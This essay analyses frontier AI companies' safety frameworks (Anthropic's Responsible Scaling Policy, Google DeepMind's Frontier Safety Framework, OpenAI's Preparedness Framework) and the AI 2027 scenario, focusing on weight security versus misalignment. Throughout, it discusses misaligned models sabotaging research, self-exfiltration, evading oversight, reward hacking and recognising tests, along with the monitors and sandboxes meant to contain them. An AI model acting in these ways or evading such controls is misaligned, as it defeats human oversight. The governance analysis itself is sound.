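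In AI 2027, restricting who knows about the models also keeps out people who could help make them safe. In January 2027, only 200 OpenBrain employees know what Agent-2 can do, and ten of them work on alignment. In May the government demands security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they will become whistleblowers. OpenBrain doesn't tell Britain's AI institute about its newest models, because it promised to share models only before releasing them outside the company. In the slowdown ending, one of OpenBrain's first steps is to bring in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five and which it could have done months earlier.

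Secrecy also nearly prevented the vote. The White House was already uneasy, but it set up the Oversight Committee only after someone leaked the memo. If clearances and wiretaps had worked perfectly, they might have stopped the leaker as well as the spies.

OpenBrain makes a worse mistake when it puts Agent-4, the system under suspicion, in charge of its cybersecurity. It does so because the danger of infiltration by Chinese hackers is extreme and no person hacks as well as Agent-4. Agent-4 has no reason to escape, because it will get to design its successor if it stays and seems helpful. Kokotajlo and colleagues think staying is more likely than a breakout, though they admit they could be wrong.

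Dean's estimates suggest that weight security does little to stop a model from acting unmonitored while it stays on the company's computers. For December 2027, he gives OpenBrain's best model an 80% chance of being able to run unmonitored work on some of those computers and a 30% chance of being able to copy itself out. For DeepCent's model, he gives 50% and 10%, having lowered the second figure from 50% because of DeepCent's SL5-class protection. These are guesses anchored to a poll of ten people, but the general pattern is plausible, especially if the model also writes most of the security code.

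Good security can also make people complacent. One argument against the worried researchers is that Agent-4 can't do much harm even if it is misaligned, because it is in a secure data centre and Agent-3 is watching it. Officials also pay too little attention to misalignment. In August, much of the White House is planning how to beat China, while a far smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. Even when the intelligence agencies consider a rogue AI, their main fear is that it might ally itself with a foreign adversary.

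Rivalry also hinders cooperation between governments. In June 2028, American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The refusal is understandable, because Chinese officials are protecting their weights as RAND would advise, but they lose their best chance of detecting the misalignment.

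### What has come true so far

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared it with actual events. On the measures they could quantify, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had forecast. At that rate, they estimated, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

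That review covers 2025. The theft, the government's response and the committee's vote are all set in 2027, so it is too early to judge any of them right or wrong. If all the scenario's events unfolded at 65% of the pace it describes, the theft would move from February 2027 to about February 2028, though spies need not follow the pace of AI research.

Dean made several security forecasts for the end of 2025. For example, he expected that OpenBrain, the stand-in for the leading American company, would still be at SL2 for its weights, and that about ten of its 1,500 best-informed employees would be leaking secrets to China. Outsiders would struggle to check either forecast. He expects companies to tighten security largely because their models are becoming dangerous, so slower AI progress may also delay the security work and give defenders no extra time to reach SL5.

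A scenario can't show that any of this will happen. Each added step makes the whole story less probable, although the detail tends to make it more convincing. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their work guesswork and warn that their uncertainty grows sharply after 2026. They say neither ending is a recommendation, though they think the vote to slow down is the better choice.

AI 2027 can show that a set of beliefs is consistent and which of them matter most to the outcome. Theft, a race and misalignment are compatible, so people can worry about both China and the models. The theft happens in both endings, but humanity survives in only one, so anyone who cites the scenario as a reason to build SL5 data centres should also explain why a President who wouldn't stop with a three-month lead would stop with a six-month lead.

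## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has at least tried to decide in advance how large a lead would justify a pause, which the President in AI 2027 never does. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more dangerous. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to hold back a dangerous model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safeguards that it doesn't yet match. Before that, it promised to stop regardless of what competitors did.

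Anthropic published the policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy was the first safety framework from an AI company, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by mid-November 2026 and keeps a public log of the changes. Readers can use the log to check whether Anthropic's promises about theft have been firmer than its promises about misalignment.

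### What ASL-3 security covered

Anthropic later summarised its 2023 pledge as "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The safeguards are grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a security standard, which protects the weights, and a deployment standard, which limits misuse.

In 2023, one trigger for stronger safeguards was a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help. The October 2024 revision, version 2.0, turned this trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer have to apply them automatically. Anthropic had decided that such abilities, at the level it first considered, did not justify ASL-3. Under the same revision, ASL-2, the baseline level, no longer required protection against distillation.

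Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the fullest account of ASL-3. A model would need ASL-3 protections if, for example, it could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic would then have to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. The attackers it had in mind included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It excluded about ten groups with state-level resources, as well as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It expected the work to occupy 5–10% of its employees.

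If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, even with interim measures, Anthropic would delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. A footnote adds that training could then resume even if the safeguards against misuse were not ready. The detailed rules on pausing training were therefore about theft. They didn't cover a model that Anthropic couldn't show to be aligned, though the general pledge presumably would have.

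### The footnote on insiders

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, when all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2. Its only notable change was to a footnote about employees. ASL-3 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded every insider who was either sophisticated or working for a state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections that month, as MarketNews notes in a summary of a later company announcement.

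Anthropic logged this as a minor revision, but the footnote's definition of "sophisticated" makes it a substantial one. A sophisticated insider is anyone, whatever their skill, who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The revised ASL-3 standard therefore required protection against employees only if they had no such access. After May 2025, Anthropic could meet its own standard without being able to stop an engineer with access who took a bribe from a criminal gang, which is the kind of thief RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

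Anthropic explains its reasons in the change log attached to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For weapons, it feared that many people would get a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a request phrased to get past the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so it thought employees added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it thought the danger was mostly that the AI systems themselves would sabotage the company's work, which doesn't require theft.

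The argument about weapons is weak. A single employee can leak a model, and if the thief or a buyer posts the file online, many people will have it permanently. Anthropic's argument is stronger if it means that most thieves would keep such a valuable file to themselves, but then it relies on the thief's discretion.

Its argument about research is stronger and more relevant to the question of displacement. Anthropic had based its rules for pausing on weight security, and here it admitted that weight security was mostly the wrong remedy for a misaligned model. But this is an odd reason to care less about insiders. A model that does research inside the company is also a trusted insider, and barriers against engineers with access to the weights would probably hinder the model too.

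The timing also looks bad. Anthropic relaxed the standard in the month it had to meet it, which invites the suspicion that it couldn't have met the old one. Its stated reasons concern the threat, not the cost or difficulty of the safeguards, so they don't show whether it could have. Because the policy's wording is exact, readers can at least see what Anthropic removed.

### The affirmative case

Anthropic's main promise about misalignment applied once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company, a threshold it called AI R&D-4. When a model reached it, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and would write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would cover what the model could do, the evidence about its alignment,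 and safeguards such as monitoring.

This promise was useful because it put the burden of proof on the developer. If a company only has to respond to signs of misalignment, it can continue as long as it finds none, and a deceptive model may not show any. A company that has to make an affirmative case must explain why the lack of signs is reassuring. But Anthropic's own executives would decide whether a model had reached the threshold and whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

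Anthropic never declared that a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic didn't say that it was unable to show this for Opus 4.6, but given how it described its evidence, a stricter reader of the rule could have concluded that it was.

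In practice the company did much of what the promise required. That same day it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, having committed when it launched Opus 4.5 to write one for every clearly more capable model. The report was something like an affirmative case, though the company did not accept that it had to make one. The report was still valuable, but the policy set no consequences if it was unconvincing.

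### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the 2025 requirements with the current version, 3.4, which keeps this structure.

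| Danger | Required of Anthropic in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.4 | Recommended to the industry in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security and deployment standards | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe much more likely |
| A misaligned model sabotages important work | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case, from AI R&D-4 | Publish the state of the models and of the monitoring | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage with catastrophic effects |
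| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against states, and probably an affirmative case | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments, reviewed reports | Security at roughly RAND's SL4, and strong evidence that models lack dangerous goals |

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to MarketNews, Anthropic also found that capability thresholds were less clear than expected, and that a company could hardly meet the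 requirements of the highest ASLs alone.

That last difficulty suggests that the strict security promise contributed to Anthropic dropping the pause pledge. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed protection against states. Anthropic had never written a full ASL-4 standard. If it had kept the pledge, it might have had to stop for a long time over a security problem it couldn't solve alone, even if its alignment work was going well. Anthropic might have found it easier to keep a pledge that required a pause if it suspected a model was misaligned, but not if its security was imperfect.

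In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, defended the new version in a personal capacity. He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had encouraged that impression by calling the policy an explicit commitment, in almost every conversation on the subject, and inviting him to hold the company to it.

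In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic abandoned promises, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. In a follow-up, he adds that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. GovAI's researchers were more forgiving. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice, though they said the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic behaved and how other companies reacted.

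Karnofsky is right about the text, but his defence implies that the old policy was less valuable than it seemed. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and the most common harm is that competitors get ahead. If competition was always a good enough reason to drop the promise, the promise offered little protection in the situation it was meant for.

### Whether the security promises were firmer

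Anthropic's earlier commitments were certainly more precise. It had named the attackers it would stop and said what it would do if it couldn't stop them, whereas the affirmative case depended on its own idea of acceptable risk. Anthropic also kept part of its promise. ASL-3 protections have been in force since May 2025, and it still commits to maintaining them.

Anthropic's commitments were precise, but it later weakened them. It narrowed the list of attackers it had promised to defend against just as ASL-3 was coming into force. It then changed protection against states from a requirement to a recommendation before any of its models had officially needed that protection. Both changes are easy to find because the original wording was exact.

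Anthropic also weakened its promise on misalignment, though outsiders could see less of that change than of the changes to its security promises. It decided, on evidence it called subjective, that it did not yet have to make the affirmative case, and then removed the threshold that would have required it. Its analysis of misalignment has since become longer and more regular, but the policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop if the analysis is unconvincing.

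### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. An appendix to the policy applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. If clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as long as necessary, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

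Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs eight months to make that argument. It would delay for perhaps four months, until its lead no longer seemed significant, and could then go ahead without the argument. As in Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States, the size of the lead limits the time available for safety work.

The burden of proof also favours going ahead. The promise binds Anthropic only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and stops binding it once Anthropic no longer believes it has a lead. Such evidence will rarely exist, because competitors develop models in private.

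Anthropic separately promises that if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay if it has to. That leaves the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is the main danger in race models. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to pause.

Under these rules, preventing theft directly affects alignment work. If a competitor stole the weights during the delay, Anthropic would lose its lead and would no longer have to wait. Good security keeps the promise in force longer, but it cannot create the lead that the promise depends on.

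In its industry recommendations, Anthropic also calls for security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. It says developers who are bound by one "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". By this reasoning, a Chinese company under credible safety rules would be less of a threat than an American one without any, so the concern is very different from beating China.

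But Anthropic's chief executive also uses national rivalry as an argument against stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He still argues for slowing down enough to develop AI safely and for cooperating with China on safety.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

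Version 3.0 replaced many of the old commitments with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments". It says it will try not to lower goals merely because it can't reach them.

Anthropic has met several goals, some early. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before the deadline. It judged the system by comparing the results with what outside participants in its bug bounty programmes had found between April and September. All three are useful, but none is about misalignment,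 where progress is harder to set as a goal because nobody can count the deceptive tendencies a model still has.

Risk Reports cover misalignment much more thoroughly. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, explaining the remaining risk from its models and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic can still excuse a risk by arguing that other developers would impose similar ones anyway, but it has to say so, which makes the excuse harder to hide. It also needs explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission.

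Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment as its first threat, in more than 60 pages. The analysis makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up in all situations and has gone unnoticed. The report lists the security of the weights as one of several measures that could block a misaligned model, alongside sandboxing, which confines the programs a model runs, and reviews of the code it writes. In this report, theft prevention is a small part of the work on misalignment and hasn't replaced it.

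The report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes, but it has a conflict of interest if the assessment is wrong. Anthropic recognises this problem in its industry recommendations, warning that by the time AI systems do most of the research, they may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

One of Anthropic's plans for that stage treats people and models as a single security problem. The company plans to keep complete logs of AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". These logs would be useful against a misaligned model even if nobody wanted to steal it. They would also help guard against trusted insiders, a threat Anthropic had excluded from ASL-3. The strictest rules, which would restrain even the chief executive, appear only among the recommendations to the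 industry.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a more practical objection from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin complains that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding rules on models used inside the company. Anthropic itself expects the risk of sabotage to be greatest there in the near term.

### Reaching the threshold in November 2026

The old policy's strictest requirements would have applied to a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. Anthropic now considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold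 each year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would raise that to about 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI assistance that only offset a slowdown elsewhere, because progress might then stay steady instead of accelerating. The change took effect a week before the date of the model assessment in the August Risk Report. The insider footnote had similar timing, but the July wording postponed the result by four months at most.

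On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It explained that it had relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

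Version 2.2 would not necessarily have required state-proof security at this point, since its threshold applied to what an individual model could do. But Anthropic would have had to treat Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, which is hard to do with an uncertain assessment. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must do ambitious security research, but it only recommends that developers reach SL4.

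Outsiders can't easily check the decision. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than double. According to Zinner, the research group METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report. Zinner also reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they had crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, whose view in November was that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

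METR had unusual access, but couldn't publish much of what it saw. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thought publishing a "roadmap" for faster progress would be worse.

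He may be right, since a rival that learned how to automate research would leave everyone less time for alignment. But redacting reports to guard algorithmic insights also withholds evidence that would help outsiders judge how quickly the risk of losing control is growing, because competitors would like to have that evidence too. To limit this problem, the policy requires an outside reviewer to see the full Risk Report whenever it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. In July, though, Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed it to at least 200 employees, because some of the material was too sensitive to share more widely.

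Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down, because its promises to delay still require clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that its competitors have better safeguards. The filing said only that the company was "evaluating the implications". Amodei did announce a six-week delay. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that it will stay in place until January and may continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress. He presented the delay as voluntary, so Anthropic can end it when it chooses.

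## Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks

Google DeepMind and OpenAI, like Anthropic, match their safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Both want security in place while they are still developing a model, but most of their requirements about misalignment apply only once they start using it. Early security makes sense because thieves can copy a half-finished model, but delaying the misalignment requirements makes less sense because a misaligned model can also do harm before anyone deploys it. For example, OpenAI had not yet released the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

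### A security level for each threshold

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) consists mainly of thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. For each threshold, Google recommends a security level based on RAND's scale.

Google recommends the same security level, which it calls level 2+, at its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for large-scale manipulation. Level 2+ builds on RAND's SL2, which RAND had warned was not designed to stop insiders, by adding protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. The additions may include background checks, a team that watches for insider threats, and exercises in which testers imitate a sophisticated hacking group.

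Google explains each choice of security level by who would want to steal the model and how much stopping them would harm innovation. People who need an AI's help to make a biological weapon mostly lack the means to break into Google. States might well want a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects defenders to adapt after a theft, partly by automating their own defences. It therefore doesn't think higher security levels are worth the harm to innovation.

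Google recommends higher security levels for models that do AI research. It recommends SL3 once its models have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and SL4 once a model can do the whole job of any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. Anyone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could soon build far more dangerous ones. Google includes "AI systems" among those who might do this, so its concern extends beyond human thieves.

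Google DeepMind stops at SL3 for the lower threshold because it expects the speed-up to come from models embedded in the company's own tools and procedures, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. This is a sensible argument about theft, but it offers no reassurance about misalignment, because a misaligned model at that level already has those tools and procedures around it and doesn't need to take its weights anywhere.

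Google adds that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It believes its security recommendations will do little good unless every leading developer follows them. However, Google can continue with a model that lacks the recommended security if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give similar models. Suppose Google and two other companies have each automated their research and stopped at SL3. Google could stay at SL3 and still comply with its framework. If the other two had the same rule, each company could justify staying at SL3 by citing the others.

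Google also adopts only the goals of RAND's levels, not the measures RAND lists for each one. Outsiders can therefore tell which attackers SL4 should stop, but not which defenses Google will build.

### How Google DeepMind treats misalignment

Before version 3.1 of its framework, Google treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory subject. It has now merged misalignment with automated AI research and no longer calls it exploratory, though it still describes its safeguards in this area as provisional. Google says the whole framework is based on early research and will probably change substantially.

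The new version also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One of them concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can identify its circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from using the model internally. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model very probably lacks dangerous tendencies.

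At the two research thresholds, Google must also write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. Google's safety case might cover the model's tendencies, past incidents, and how well the safeguards would work against a model trying to get round them. Google must approve the safety case before releasing the model or using it internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research or building security systems.

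Google's framework makes adequate security a condition of further development, but it makes safeguards against misalignment a condition only of use, so Google can continue training a model without an approved safety case. On a strict reading, Google would have to stop improving a trustworthy model whose weights it couldn't secure, but could keep improving a model it suspected of deceiving its testers if the weights were secure. This has some justification, since Google may fix the deceptive model through further training. A better rule would allow training meant to fix the problem but not training meant to make the model more capable.

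It is also unclear who would approve the safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes earlier wording from Google that named three internal councils as possible reviewers. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Its new governance section is one paragraph long, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin. The review generally welcomes the update but notes that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

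### OpenAI's required controls and possible safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

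OpenAI says it "will require" 16 security practices for High models. They include encryption, strict limits on who can access which systems, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits. OpenAI aligns them with established standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue. The practices are specific, but nearly all of them would suit a bank equally well. OpenAI doesn't mention model weights in the list or name the attackers it expects to stop. Google is clear about the attackers in its security commitments but commits to few fixed measures.

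For misaligned models, OpenAI gives five claims that it might make to show that severe harm is unlikely:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems would catch harmful actions in time.
- It lacks the access it would need.

OpenAI could rely on one or more of these claims for each way the harm might happen. The claims about ability, oversight and access don't depend on the model's values, and OpenAI describes fairly exact tests for them. Testers could train a deliberately hostile agent and count how often the monitors catch it. They could also have the model attack a weakened copy of the company's defences. If it can't break those, it probably can't break the real ones. The claim about values is much harder to test, because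 OpenAI would be relying on a lack of significant evidence of misbehaviour.

OpenAI calls these "potential safeguards" and warns readers not to treat its examples as a definitive list. The warning also covers the security practices, but OpenAI promises to require those, which it does not do for the potential safeguards.

OpenAI clearly requires safeguards against misalignment at only one threshold. A model rated High for cyberattacks needs them before large-scale use inside the company, because it might break through the systems that confine and monitor it. For a model rated High for improving AI, the only specific requirement is the list of security practices, which defend against intruders. OpenAI's reason for setting that threshold is broader than security, because it says its safety research, operations and security all need to be well advanced before a model becomes Critical. Yet the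 framework doesn't specifically require OpenAI to check the model's work for sabotage, even though the model does the work of hundreds of engineers. A separate part of the framework proposes a report on misalignment safeguards if the model can also carry out long harmful tasks unaided, but only as a "potential response".

This comes close to displacement, because OpenAI named a danger to human control and responded by requiring a security measure. But national rivalry explains it poorly, because neither company's framework names China or any other rival state.

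### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) accurately reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, but the clause also sets conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove it.

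The clause makes some sense for misuse. If terrorists can already get what they need from a rival's unguarded model, refusing to help them does less good. But a second misaligned model adds to the danger from the first. If two models each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 4% (1 − 0.98² = 3.96%). OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent it from relaxing safeguards in this case, if it applies the condition strictly.

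When Google judges its safeguards against misuse, it considers what similar models from other companies can already do. Its list of considerations for misalignment does not include this comparison, so on this point its rules on misalignment are firmer than its rules on misuse or security.

Google DeepMind's security rules let it consider how well competitors protect equally capable models. If a competitor's model is easy to steal, better security at Google may make little difference to a thief. But Google notes that the same barriers also protect against a model that copies itself out. If Google relaxed its security to match a competitor's, its own model could escape more easily.

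### Automated AI research under the two frameworks

The table compares what each company requires when models take over AI research.

| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trigger | AI progress has become substantially faster than historical rates | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 |
| Higher trigger | The model can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
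| Security duty | SL3, then SL4 (both recommended), or security that Google judges adequate | 16 practices at High; a standard still to be written at Critical |
| Alignment duty | Safeguards and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | None specific to this ability at High; safeguards still to be written at Critical |
| Who checks | An unnamed internal governance function | An internal advisory group recommends, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision |
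| What happens on failure | Google withholds the model from those uses, but can keep training it if security is adequate | OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model; it halts development of a Critical one |

OpenAI has the stricter rule at the highest capability level. It must stop developing a model that fully automates AI research until it has written standards for both safeguards and security. But its trigger is much higher than Anthropic's, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. Progress at three times the 2024 pace would pass Anthropic's threshold but could still fall short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google's lower trigger has no numerical threshold.

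OpenAI's internal checks are easier to identify than Google's but not very independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and can decide without them. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors is the only body described in the framework that can overrule the leadership.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the summer of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had already found that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards, not solely a response to the break-in.

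OpenAI's first steps with Astra were mostly security measures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and monitoring for signs of misalignment. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI formally rated the model Critical under its existing framework and discussed the safeguards it required at that level, including alignment and monitoring. In April 2025 it had not yet written a Critical standard. Waiting let the company base its requirements on a real model, but also postponed much of the decision until it had a valuable product to release.

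The August changes included rules on misbehaving models that were much more precise than the list of possible safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI now has automated systems that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which check for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. If an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

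OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller experiments first. Judged by pace, this counts against displacement, because OpenAI used at least part of the delay to study how its models behave. Security did slow research, since many projects had to wait for safer computing environments. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to those environments first, which was the right order if everyone had to wait.

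### Safety cases before further training

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed extending safety cases from deployment to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would correct the order of duties in both frameworks, because a developer would have to argue that a model was safe to keep training as well as safe to use.

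The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines under three headings. The first is alignment training. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score well on a task. They should clean up the training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit them, track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and block progress if that exceeds set limits. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning. If they did, the model might learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, and people monitoring it would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

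To contain the model, developers would use partly trained versions of it to attack its sandbox, and would close any gaps they found. They would also test every outside service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. They would record the agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit, and use live monitoring that alerts a person and automatically pauses the run before it leads to harm.

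Most of these measures would work against a misaligned model that nobody wanted to steal, so they do well on the test of remedy. Some of the containment measures would also hinder thieves. But the proposal doesn't cover the use of models inside or outside the company, and OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" rather than something it already produces. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the practices into formal rules. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* fairly concludes that the proposal might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI implemented all of it.

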